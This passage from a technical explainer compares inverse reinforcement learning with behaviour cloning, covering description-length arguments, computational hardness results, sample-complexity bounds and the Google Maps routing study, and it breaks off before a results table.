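In a grid of 100 by 100 cells, an agent moves one cell north, south, east or west at each step, and a run ends when it reaches the goal cell. There are 10,000 possible goals, so naming one takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A policy written as a table needs an entry for every cell. Each entry picks one of four moves, which takes 2 bits, so the table takes 20,000 bits, about 1,500 times as many as the goal.

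The goal also comes from a far smaller set. There are 10,000 goals, but 4 to the power of 10,000 tables.

This comparison is uneven because the goal comes from a restricted list, while the policy can be any table of actions. If the reward in each cell could take any of 256 values, writing it down would take 8 bits per cell, or 80,000 bits in total, four times as many as the policy takes. If we instead allow only policies that head for a single cell by a fixed rule, there are 10,000 to choose from, and 13.3 bits are enough to name one.

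A planner, meaning anything that turns a reward function into a policy, gives one policy for each reward. Any set of rewards therefore leads to at most as many policies as it has members, and often fewer. The two-room world has infinitely many possible pairs of rewards, but ignoring ties, the only optimal policies are going to A and going to B. The assumption that the demonstrator is heading for one cell is what shrinks the set of candidates in the grid. A reward function is a convenient way to state that assumption, but a learner that fits policies could make it too.

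### How much longer the policy can be

A program can also describe the grid policy more briefly than the table does. On an open grid, it can produce every entry from one rule: if the goal is in another column, move towards that column, and otherwise move towards the goal's row. The rule fails when walls are in the way, but a program can still produce the table from the goal, a map of the walls and a general method for finding shortest paths.

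To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Let π be a policy that a planner p produces from a reward R in a world with map M, where the map includes the dynamics and the discount factor. Then

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(M) + K(p) + c

The constant c is the length of the few instructions that feed the reward and the map to the planner. The inequality holds because the combined program is one description of the policy, and the shortest description can't be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the same step when they say that applying a planner to a reward adds little complexity. So however large the table, the policy's shortest description exceeds the reward's by at most the length of the map and the planner, plus c.

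Suppose the path-finding method takes 250 characters of code, or 2,000 bits, and the walls follow no pattern, so that the map needs one bit for each cell. The total is then about 12,000 bits:

| What the learner stores | One goal | Ten goals |
|---|---|---|
| A table for each goal | 20,000 bits | 200,000 bits |
| Goals, map and planner | about 12,000 bits | about 12,100 bits |
| Goals only, with map and planner already in hand | 13.3 bits | 133 bits |

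The saving is therefore real for a learner who already has the map and the planner, or who would otherwise store the table. It grows with the number of goals, because the learner can use the same map and planner for all of them. A learner who has neither and will need only one policy saves much less.

Taxi routes show that a goal can be much simpler than the actions that serve it on a real road network too. The Pittsburgh network from the previous section had over 300,000 road segments. A table with the next turn from every segment towards every destination would have about 90 billion entries. Ziebart's reward needed 22 weights, plus about 18 bits to name the destination. Choosing turns from the reward also requires the road map, which is large but already exists.

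*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to illustrate an objective that is simpler than the means. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. In terms of the inequality, the extra complexity of the means comes from the street layout. The visitor already knows the goal and could predict most of the turns with a street map, which they can presumably read.

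A policy also contains details that have nothing to do with the goal. On the open grid, each of the 99 × 99 = 9,801 cells outside the goal's row and column has two equally good moves. A demonstrator who settled each tie with a coin toss, and then stuck to the result, would reach the goal as fast as anyone, but almost any such policy would take about 9,800 bits to record. The inequality still holds, because a planner that reproduces this demonstrator has to contain the tosses too. A reward leaves them out, which makes it simpler in a useful way for someone who only wants to reach the goal and doesn't need to predict every move.

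A learner of policies can still find the short description. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, a post from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, discusses the objection that goals are easier to learn because the simplest form of a policy is often "a goal and a world model". Christiano replies that a system trained to choose good actions can use goal inference as one of its methods. It can watch what people do, work out what they seem to want, and act on that. This works only if the learner is flexible enough to represent a planner internally, which rules out one that fits a lookup table or a small decision tree.

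### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, one could design a language in which a particular grid policy is written as the single character "0". Switching between ordinary languages won't change which is simpler when one description takes 13 bits and the other 20,000, but it might when they differ by only a few dozen bits.

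The choice of language matters in practice because a learner describes rewards in terms of what it observes. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward in driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "our personal happiness". Writing happiness as a function of the positions and speeds of cars is difficult, and the formula could be very long.

The opposite also happens when some other quantity is easier to express in terms of the observations than the intended one. Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the points scored in Atari games from images of the screen. In Seaquest, the network relied mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment a point is scored. Whether the display has changed is a much simpler function of the pixels than a rule about what happened in the game. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to be useful, the network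 tracked the ball instead.

### Easy to score, hard to solve

The grid's planner is a short program, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long it takes to run. Rawat and Rust explain that a standard pass of the planning calculation takes on the order of |A||S|² arithmetic operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, and that the number of states rises exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. If the grid had six dimensions instead of two, naming the goal would take about 40 bits, but the planner would have a trillion cells to plan for. Planners can avoid much of this work when the problem has helpful structure, as an open grid does. For problems with continuous states and actions in general, Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

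That result is about the work of finding a policy. Feng and Zhong (2023) instead study how much computation it takes to use one, that is, to get from a state to the right action. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, they build decision processes in which the best action is hard to compute even though the reward and dynamics are easy to compute.

Their construction uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or". A term is a variable or its negation, and the variables can be true (1) or false (0). An example with three variables is

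(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z)

The question is whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes every clause true. Here x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 does. Feng and Zhong turn such a formula, with n variables and n clauses, into a decision process with two actions, 0 and 1:

1. The state consists of the formula, a list of n bits that all start at 0, and a counter.
2. On the first step, action 0 means "give up" and action 1 means "try".
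3. An agent that tries spends the next n steps setting the bits. Its action on each step becomes the value of the next bit.
4. On the last step, this agent receives a reward of 1 if the bits make the formula true, and 0 if they don't.
5. An agent that gave up waits for the same number of steps and then receives 0.5.

For the example formula, the agent should try and then play 1, 0, 0, which earns a reward of 1.

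The dynamics and the reward are both simple. Each action changes at most one bit and the counter. To compute the reward, a circuit looks up the value of every term, checks that each clause has at least one true term, and then checks that all the clauses passed. It can handle all the clauses at once, so a longer formula needs more logic gates but no more layers. Computer scientists call this a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size, where "polynomial size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n.

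Choosing the best first action is harder. The agent should try only if some assignment makes the formula true, because trying can then earn 1, which beats the 0.5 for giving up, and otherwise earns 0. Finding the optimal first action therefore means solving 3-SAT for the formula the agent faces. That makes computing the policy NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Every known method takes exponential time on the worst formulas. Feng and Zhong extend the construction to any other NP-complete problem, such as packing a knapsack. They also show that a neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the reward and dynamics but not the optimal policy, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

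In this example the policy can be written in a few lines, but running it can take a huge amount of computation. The program is "test every assignment, play one that works, and give up if none does". With 100 variables, it may have to test 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰.

The result is about a policy that handles every formula, and the gap depends on the formula varying. If the agent only faced one formula, its best behaviour would be a fixed sequence of at most n + 1 choices that matter, and a learner could copy it after one demonstration. Feng and Zhong compare the formula to road conditions and weather, which a driver can't change but which vary between journeys.

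A learner that infers the reward can check whether an assignment wins, but it still has to find one that does, so the hard computation moves from the policy to the planner. This helps if the learner has more time to search than a single pass through a network allows. The same difference between checking an answer and producing one also arises in the training of language models.

### When the policy is easy too

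In Feng and Zhong's other class of decision processes, the reward and the dynamics are again easy to compute, but the optimal policy is too. The state contains a logic circuit with n nodes and a list of their values, all unknown at first. On each step the agent picks a node, and the environment fills in its value if the values of its inputs are already known. The agent earns a reward when the circuit's output is 1. The agent can act optimally by working through the circuit, picking nodes whose inputs are known. It doesn't need to know in advance whether the output will be 1, because it loses nothing by finding out.

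Predicting how much reward the agent will get is the hard part, because it requires evaluating the whole circuit. Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal Q-function is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and parallel computing is unlikely to speed it up much.

An earlier example, from *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023), works in the same way. Each state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and only the row of all zeros earns a reward. From 0110 the agent can reach the reward by flipping the two middle bits. From 0111 it never can, because flipping two bits at a time keeps the number of 1s odd. Computing the optimal Q-function therefore requires determining whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can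 do. But the policy is just to flip any two 1s. The Q-function is hard only by this strict standard, since an ordinary program can count the 1s in a single pass.

The Q-function tends to be the hardest of these objects because the best action is simply the one with the largest Q-value. As long as the number of actions is moderate, the policy therefore can't be much harder to compute than the Q-function. No such rule relates the difficulty of computing the policy to that of computing the reward and dynamics. Feng and Zhong give a counterexample in which the dynamics are complicated but the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including the simplest. They regard such cases as pathological and leave a full classification open.

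They also tested the ordering on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". They trained an agent for each robot, recorded up to 300,000 of its steps, and fitted networks of various sizes to the reward, the dynamics, the agent's policy and its Q-function. In every setting the networks fitted the reward and the dynamics best, the policy less well and the Q-function worst. This is limited evidence about goals in general, because engineers wrote the rewards for these simulators as short formulas, such as forward speed minus a penalty for effort, which a network can learn easily. The experiment does show that good movement is harder to represent than a simple rule for scoring it.

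### Choices, reflexes and habits

The grid and the 3-SAT process both need many steps of planning. When the agent makes only one choice, there is nothing to plan, and the advantage disappears. Feng and Zhong note that on the last step of a task, the Q-function is just the reward. Once the reward for each available action is computed, the policy only has to pick the action with the highest reward.

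A reward can take more bits to describe than the policy that serves it. Suppose a diner always orders the same dish from a menu of 16. The policy takes 4 bits, enough to name the dish. A reward that scores each dish from 0 to 255 takes 128 bits, and almost all of them describe dishes the diner never orders.

Behaviour can be simpler than the preferences behind it, even when it unfolds over many steps. A householder may turn on the heating whenever the temperature drops below 19 degrees. A single number describes this policy, while the preferences behind it may include comfort at each temperature, the price of fuel and a dislike of noise. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies problems in which the optimal policy divides the states into a few regions with one action each. Under suitable conditions, the complexity of this division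 depends on the number of actions, while the value function can grow more complicated as the state space grows.

Reflexes and habits take this further, because the agent hardly looks at the state at all. The mutual information between states and actions measures how much an agent's actions depend on its state. It is the average number of bits that an action reveals about the state. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent starts in room A or room B. If the agent presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B, its first press reveals the room, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If it presses "stay" in both rooms, the mutual information is zero. This measure counts bits per decision, so it can never exceed 2 for the grid policy, however many cells the grid has.

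*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that are penalised for this kind of complexity. They maximise reward minus β times the mutual information between states and actions. As β rises, the agents rely more on a common set of default actions and respond to the state only where doing so gains enough extra reward. If a demonstrator is like this, its behaviour is simpler than the policy that would maximise its reward alone. This makes the behaviour easier to copy, but an observer who wants to recover the reward also has to account for the penalty.

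In robotics, whether the goal is simpler than the actions depends on the task. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, advise engineers to choose between behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning by asking which gives "the most parsimonious description of the desired behavior". For a four-legged robot that has to cross rough ground, they favour a reward. A rule that scores the stability of each foothold will apply to new terrain, unlike a record of where the feet went on one hillside. For tasks that involve handling objects, such as tying a knot, they lean towards behaviour cloning. It is often hard to say which features of the scene the reward should depend on, but a robot can learn directly how the demonstrated movements vary with the situation.

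They think a direct mapping to actions is often the most compact choice, and that a reward is more compact mainly when the agent acts deliberately and plans far ahead. This view is much more cautious than the presupposition Abbeel and Ng described.

Even a movement that takes planning can have a short description. Abbeel and Ng mention the minimum-jerk principle, according to which people and other primates move their limbs so as to keep changes in acceleration as small as possible. This one-line goal explains a whole curve of positions and speeds. But for a straight reach that starts and ends at rest, the curve also has a one-line formula. After a fraction τ of the time, the hand has covered a fraction 10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵ of the distance. The formula follows from the goal by calculus, so here the planner is short and quick, and the policy is barely longer than the reward. The principle shortens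 the description more when it covers many movements, such as reaches that have to pass through a point on the way, each of which would otherwise need its own formula.

### A reward that restates the policy

Every policy is optimal for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann define R_π, which assigns 1 to the action that the policy π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. An agent that maximises only immediate reward will follow π, and so will one that plans ahead, because following π gets the maximum reward at every step.

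To write down R_π, one needs a description of π and a few extra instructions, so

K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + c′

where c′ is another constant. It follows that every policy has some reward that is hardly longer than the policy itself. If we are free to choose the reward, it never loses the comparison of lengths by more than a constant.

This gives no support to the idea that goals are simple, because R_π contains only the policy. On the 100 by 100 grid, R_π would reward one particular move in each cell, and a learner that stored it cell by cell would need the same 20,000 bits as before. In the two-room world, R_π gives a reward of 1 for "switch" in A and "stay" in B. If someone rewired the buttons as in the first section, an agent with this reward would get stuck in A, as a cloned policy does, and still receive its full reward.

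The choice of reward is even wider for a softmax-rational demonstrator. The softmax counterpart of R_π is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, and as the previous section explained, adding any shaping term to it gives another reward that fits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the policy and reward change over time, and concludes that finding just any reward that fits is "not particularly meaningful". Its method instead looks for the reward that changes the fewest times, or for one that combines a few features with weights that vary over time. For example, a reward that changes twice a day can explain why someone drives to work in the morning and home in the evening. A reward that changes every minute could explain the same driving, but it would do little more than record the turns.

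So a claim that the goal is simpler has to be about a particular reward, and the demonstrator's true reward may not be short. In the two-room world, the true rewards could be two numbers with a million digits each, and the behaviour would still take 2 bits to record. A reward of zero everywhere is the shortest of all, but then the planner has to specify the entire policy. A later section discusses whether the shortest combination of planner and reward is likely to be the true one.

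### Are human goals simple enough?

An obvious objection is that human values are far more complicated than a goal cell in a grid. They include health, friendship, fairness, privacy and much else, with exceptions and trade-offs that nobody has managed to list. If the goal is that complicated, the argument from simplicity seems to fail in the cases that matter most.

Michaud and colleagues also expect human objectives to be too complicated to write out by hand, but they reply that a goal only has to be simpler than the behaviour it produces. They expect the gap in complexity between goals and policies to widen as AI systems become more capable, because the systems' policies will become much more complicated while the complexity of human objectives stays constant or grows slowly.

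The description-length bound makes this reply more precise. If the goal stays the same, a policy's shortest description can grow only as fast as the map and the planner do. A more capable system has a larger map, because it knows more about the world, and probably a more elaborate planner. So the gap in length between the policy and the goal can widen, but the extra length comes from knowledge and skill. The reply remains a prediction, because nobody has measured the length of human values or of the behaviour they lead to.

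Even a complicated goal can be simpler than the behaviour that serves it. The Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters, but a table with the next turn for every pair of road segments would have ten billion entries for a network of 100,000 segments, and the world has far more roads than that. The reward also covers only what matters to people when they choose a route. A reward for a single task can be short because most human values don't affect that task, but the same reward may leave out something important when the system does other work.

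Michaud and colleagues care about the gap because a simple reward should be easier for people to inspect. They want to catch a wrong reward by reading it, before anyone builds a policy on it. They tried this on a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. They trained a network on examples of the true reward, then tested it on handmade images. The network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules agreed in training because an agent standing on the goal hides it from view.

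Both rules are short, and policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, even in a world with two goal blocks. But if the world also contained an object that made the goal blocks disappear, an agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

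## Does a simpler reward mean fewer demonstrations?

Demonstrations usually take a skilled person's time, so a learner that needs fewer of them is useful. If there are fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies, a learner that infers the reward has fewer possibilities to rule out, so it seems it should need fewer demonstrations.

### Counting candidates

The simplest version of this argument assumes a finite list of N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. The learner sees what the demonstrator does in n randomly chosen states and picks any candidate that agrees with every observation. Call a candidate bad if it gives the wrong action in more than a share ε of states. The chance that a bad candidate agrees with all n observations is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any bad candidate on the list survives is therefore at most N × e^(−εn). To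 keep this below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the formula, the number of observations grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 possible goals, and ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. It has 4 to the power of 10,000 deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 13,863. For a learner to be wrong in at most 10 per cent of cells, with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 122 observations for the goal and about 139,000 for the policy.

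A complete run ends in the goal cell, so one run is enough to identify the goal. But if the demonstrator takes a shortest path, that run has at most 198 moves, so it fills in at most 198 of the table's 10,000 entries.

The figure of 139,000 is too pessimistic even for a table. A learner that memorises what it sees and guesses everywhere else would get 90 per cent of cells right after about 20,000 observations. More importantly, a sensible cloner doesn't treat every cell separately, as the comparison assumes. As the previous section noted, only 10,000 policies head for a single cell by a fixed rule. A cloner that searches only among them, for example with small decision trees, has as many candidates as a learner that searches among goals, so the logarithm is 9.2 for both.

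Adding walls restores the difference, because the fixed rule no longer works. A learner with a map and a planner still has only 10,000 goals to choose from, whereas a cloner has to learn the detours from the demonstrations. So knowing the dynamics accounts for much of the reduction in demonstrations that seems to come from the goal's simplicity.

Shortening the list may also remove the demonstrator's policy from it. Limiting a cloner to one action for each 10 by 10 block of cells would cut the logarithm to 139, but no such policy can steer reliably to a cell in the middle of a block.

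### Features instead of states

Abbeel and Ng proved a bound for rewards that are weighted sums of k known features. Their algorithm only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, so the data only have to be good enough to estimate k averages. They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The learner then comes within ε of the demonstrator's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of recorded runs m satisfies

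m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The proof allots half of ε to errors in the estimated averages and the other half to the algorithm's imperfect matching. The estimation errors stay within their half if each of the k averages is within ε/(2√k) of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that a given average is further off, and adding up these limits for all k features gives the formula.

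The number of runs required does not depend on the number of states. With 64 features, a grid of a million cells requires no more runs than a grid of a thousand. This advantage disappears if a user gives every state its own feature, because k, the number of features, then equals the number of states.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the factor of k, so the number of demonstrations required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They treat the problem as a game in which one player picks the weights and the other picks a policy. When the weights sum to 1, the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any single average, so the proof doesn't need to bound the errors jointly. They believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which would make this an advance in the proof rather than the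 method.

Both bounds are very cautious because they have to cover the worst reward and the least helpful demonstrator. Suppose there are 64 features, the discount factor is 0.99, and the highest conceivable value is 100. To guarantee a value within 10 of the demonstrator's with 95 per cent confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 100,000 runs, and Syed and Schapire's requires about 14,000 if planning is exact. An experiment with the same settings needed far fewer.

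### The gridworld experiment

For this experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided their 128 by 128 grids into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells. Each block had a 90 per cent chance of carrying no reward, and otherwise received a random positive weight. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy. The researchers varied the number of recorded runs from 1 to 100,000, averaged over 20 randomly generated grids, and measured each learner's value as a fraction of the demonstrator's. They compared five learners:

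- inverse reinforcement learning with one feature for each of the 64 blocks
- the same method, told in advance which blocks carry a reward but not how much
- a mimic that repeats the demonstrator's action in any cell where it has seen one, and moves at random elsewhere
- a policy that picks actions at random in each block, with the frequencies the demonstrator showed there
- a policy that always takes the demonstrator's most common action in each block

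Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few runs, and after even fewer when it was told which blocks mattered. The mimic needed many times as many runs, because it can learn what to do in a cell only from runs that visit that cell. The two block policies beat the mimic when runs were scarce, but they never matched the demonstrator, however much data they had. There are only 4⁶⁴ ways to assign one action to each block, a number whose natural logarithm is about 89, and none of them performs as well as the demonstrator.

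The design favoured the reward learners. The true reward had exactly the form they assumed, and they planned with the true dynamics, which the copying methods did not have. Abbeel and Ng point out that they counted only demonstrations and did not use the demonstrations to learn the dynamics. None of the copying methods could generalise flexibly from a cell to its neighbours, as a neural network that takes the cell's coordinates as input might. The experiment is good evidence that a few demonstrations are enough for a learner that has the true dynamics and the right features, but it is weaker evidence against cloning as people practise it.

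In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove on a simulated motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. From a single recording of 1,200 moments per style, the algorithm learned policies that visibly resembled the originals, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learned policy. The experiment did not include a policy trained to copy the driver's actions directly for comparison.

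### Does copying get worse over long tasks?

People usually expect cloning to need more data because its mistakes compound, as they did for the drifting car in the first section. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to ordinary supervised learning's assumption that test examples come from the same source as training examples.

Their analysis, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarises it, takes a demonstrator with a deterministic policy and a cloner that minimises its mistakes on the demonstrator's states. Suppose the cloner errs there with probability ε at each step of a task with T steps. The chance that it makes its first mistake at step t is at most ε. After that it may be in a state unlike anything in the data, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes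 in all. Adding up over all possible first mistakes gives at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This is the source of the T²ε bound in the first section. In the example there, with 100 decisions and a 1 per cent error rate, it allows about 50 mistakes.

A learner with a reward and a model of the dynamics is better able to recover from a mistake, because it can plan from whatever state it has reached, even one the demonstrator never visited.

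### The case that cloning scales after all

Foster, Block and Misra challenged the quadratic growth in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains a policy to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible.

The reason that long tasks need not hurt is easiest to see with deterministic policies. Go back to the list of N candidates, but count whole runs instead of single decisions. Suppose a candidate would depart from the demonstrator at some point in a share p of runs. The chance that it agrees with n complete runs is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ. By the same steps as before, the learner can be confident that its chosen policy departs from the demonstrator in a share of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n of runs. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and B, each of these runs costs at most B, so

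expected loss ≤ B × (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

This bound does not depend on the length of the task, because a run counts as one failure however many mistakes the learner makes in it. With 10,000 candidates and 122 demonstrations, the learner departs from the demonstrator in at most 10 per cent of runs, whether a run has a hundred steps or a million. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, which starts from a given error rate per decision. The bound here starts from a given number of complete runs, each of which tests every decision along the way.

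The general result also covers demonstrators that act partly at random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) restate it in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions over whole runs, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never overlap. With log-loss cloning, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The loss in reward shrinks equally fast if the demonstrator is deterministic. If the demonstrator chooses at random between actions that differ in value, the guaranteed rate slows to 1/√n.

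Four conditions have to hold:

- The set of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's. Otherwise the bound may be so loose that it guarantees nothing.
- The set is small enough, and stays small as tasks get longer. One policy that applies at every step satisfies this. A separate table for each step multiplies ln N by T.
- The total reward of a run has a limit that does not depend on T, as when the only reward is for finishing the task. If every step can earn up to 1, then B = T and the loss can grow linearly with length, though still not quadratically.
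- The learner can actually learn the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs from a finite sample.

Steering shows how the last condition can fail. A steering angle is a real number, so a cloned driver will almost never match the human's angle exactly. Every run then counts as a departure, and the argument above gives no guarantee. For settings of this kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in the worst case, the errors of smooth cloned policies grow exponentially with the length of the task. The driving game that Bagnell describes, in which more training data did not reduce failures, presumably violated at least one of these conditions.

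### When inferring and copying are the same calculation

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then compare inverse reinforcement learning with log-loss cloning on equal terms. They assume a task with a fixed number of steps and an agent that maximises its total reward plus β times the entropy of its choices. The optimal policy is then softmax-rational, and a larger β makes it more random. There are two ways to fit a reward to recorded runs.

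Maximum likelihood picks the reward whose softmax policy π makes the recorded actions most probable. A run's loss is the negative sum of ln π(a | s) over its actions.

The other method, called min-max, picks the reward r under which the recorded runs fall least short of the best attainable total. A run's loss is J*(r) minus the rewards collected in that run, where J*(r) is the highest expected total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can reach under r. Both maximum causal entropy and GAIL build on this form.

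For every run and every reward, an exact identity links the two:

J*(r) − (rewards in the run) + (luck in the run) = −β × (sum of ln π(a | s))

"Luck" is how much better the states the agent reached were than it could have expected, added up over the run. Without chance events there is no luck, so the two losses differ only by the factor β, and both methods select the same reward.

When actions have random outcomes, luck averages out over infinitely many runs but not over a few. Suppose a button leads to room B half the time, but does so in eight of ten recorded presses. The min-max method counts how much time the demonstrator spent in B, so it will attribute some of that time to a preference for B. Maximum likelihood uses only the action the demonstrator chose in each state, so this accident does not bias it. With random dynamics, however, its optimisation problem is no longer convex, and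 a search can get stuck at a poor local solution, while the min-max problem stays convex. Nobody yet knows whether a method can have both advantages in this setting.

Conversely, cloning is inverse reinforcement learning with an unusual set of candidate rewards. Each policy π in any set can be given the reward β ln π(a | s), which only restates the policy. Min-max inference over these rewards selects the same policy as log-loss cloning over the original set, with or without chance events. For data requirements, the main difference between the two approaches is which set of policies they search.

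### The same rate for both

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are a weighted sum of d features. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's runs and the learner's, which is the average amount by which the learned model's log probability of a demonstrated run falls below the true one. If the demonstrator fits the model and nothing in the environment is random, this divergence shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only in proportion to 1/√n and grew with the square of the task's length.

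When n is large, the average divergence is about d/(2n). With 22 features, as in the taxi study, and 1,000 recorded trips, it would be 0.011. In that study, switching between two ways of modelling the drivers' choices changed the average log probability of a route by 1.06, about a hundred times as much. So 1,000 trips would have been plenty if the drivers had followed the model exactly, and any remaining error would come mostly from the model's form.

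The squared error in the weights also shrinks with d/n, when we measure each direction by how much it affects behaviour. Halving the unsquared error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations. In a deterministic environment, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it starts with approximately correct weights.

The theorem requires bounded features, a minimum number of demonstrations, and that different weights always lead to different policies. It does not require the demonstrations to cover every state. If no reward in the set fits the demonstrator, the result still applies, but the learner approaches the best available imitation instead of a perfect one. For the min-max method, randomness in the dynamics can raise the effective number of features above d. The paper contains no experiments.

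Cloning achieves the same rate. Foster and colleagues proved an error of order d/n for policies in which the log probability of each action is a weighted sum of d features, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ten reward features are therefore no better than ten policy features, and the better description is the one that fits the demonstrator with fewer features.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour draw a criterion from this, leaving computing requirements aside. Inverse reinforcement learning is preferable if a few reward features explain the demonstrator but the policy is hard to write down directly, as in the grid with walls. If a few policy features are enough but no reward in the set produces that policy, cloning is preferable. For example, a householder may turn on the heating below 19 degrees out of habit. That behaviour may be hard to fit with any reward built from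 comfort and fuel prices, but a cloner needs little more than a threshold. The criterion is hard to apply because the user has to guess, before seeing much data, which of the two descriptions will be short.

Inverse reinforcement learning has another statistical advantage when the aim is good performance rather than exact imitation. If the reward used to evaluate the learner is in the candidate set, the learner only needs to match the demonstrator's average features, not its full distribution over runs. The loss shrinks with 1/√n, provided β shrinks as well. This guarantee still holds in the steering example, where cloning can fail exponentially, because two drivers with slightly different angles can still produce nearly the same features.

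### What the dynamics cost

These savings in demonstrations rely on knowledge of the dynamics, which behaviour cloning doesn't need. Abbeel and Ng, like Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, assume that the learner can work out where a policy leads, or at least try it out. In robotics, this requires a simulator or many hours of practice, either of which can be more expensive than collecting more demonstrations.

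Besides demonstrations, the learner needs computation for repeated planning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can alternate between small updates of the reward and the policy, with an optimisation error that falls as the inverse square root of the number of rounds. Halving this error therefore takes four times as many rounds.

Until recently, theorists who did not assume known dynamics usually let the learner query a simulator in any state with any action. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study two more restrictive settings. In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded runs, with the demonstrator's actions in the states that came up. In the online setting, it can explore the environment and ask what the demonstrator would do. They aim to recover every reward under which the demonstrator's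 policy is optimal. Finding only one would be trivial, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

In both settings, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. Lower bounds show that their algorithms are close to the best possible. Offline, the amount also depends on how well the recorded runs cover the states that matter for the policy under evaluation. Where coverage is poor, the algorithm is designed to underestimate the reward, so that planning with it does not favour states missing from the data. Zhao and colleagues borrowed this pessimism from methods that learn a policy from fixed data when the reward is known, and conclude that inferring rewards is "not much harder than standard RL" in this respect.

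The bound grows polynomially, but it again depends on the number of states. The 100 by 100 grid has 40,000 combinations of cell and move. Without prior knowledge of the dynamics, a learner has to find out where each combination leads, unless it can assume that "east" means the same thing everywhere. Identifying the goal still takes little data, and most of the data is needed to learn the dynamics. Whether this approach needs fewer demonstrations than cloning depends on who collects that data. A robot can explore overnight without help, but if the demonstrations also have to show how the dynamics work, much of the saving disappears.

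### Google Maps

Route recommendation avoids the problem of unknown dynamics because the road network is already known. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, modelled the world's roads as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states. They trained on the 110 million trips mentioned in the first section and validated on another 10 million. All the trips came from a two-week period and from people navigating with the app, so its suggestions had probably influenced many of the routes. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length.

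They compared the learned rewards with two baselines. One recommends the fastest route by predicted travel time. The other adds penalties that engineers had tuned by hand, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A recommendation counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. In nine cities and metropolitan areas, from Syracuse to Kolkata, the main results were as follows:

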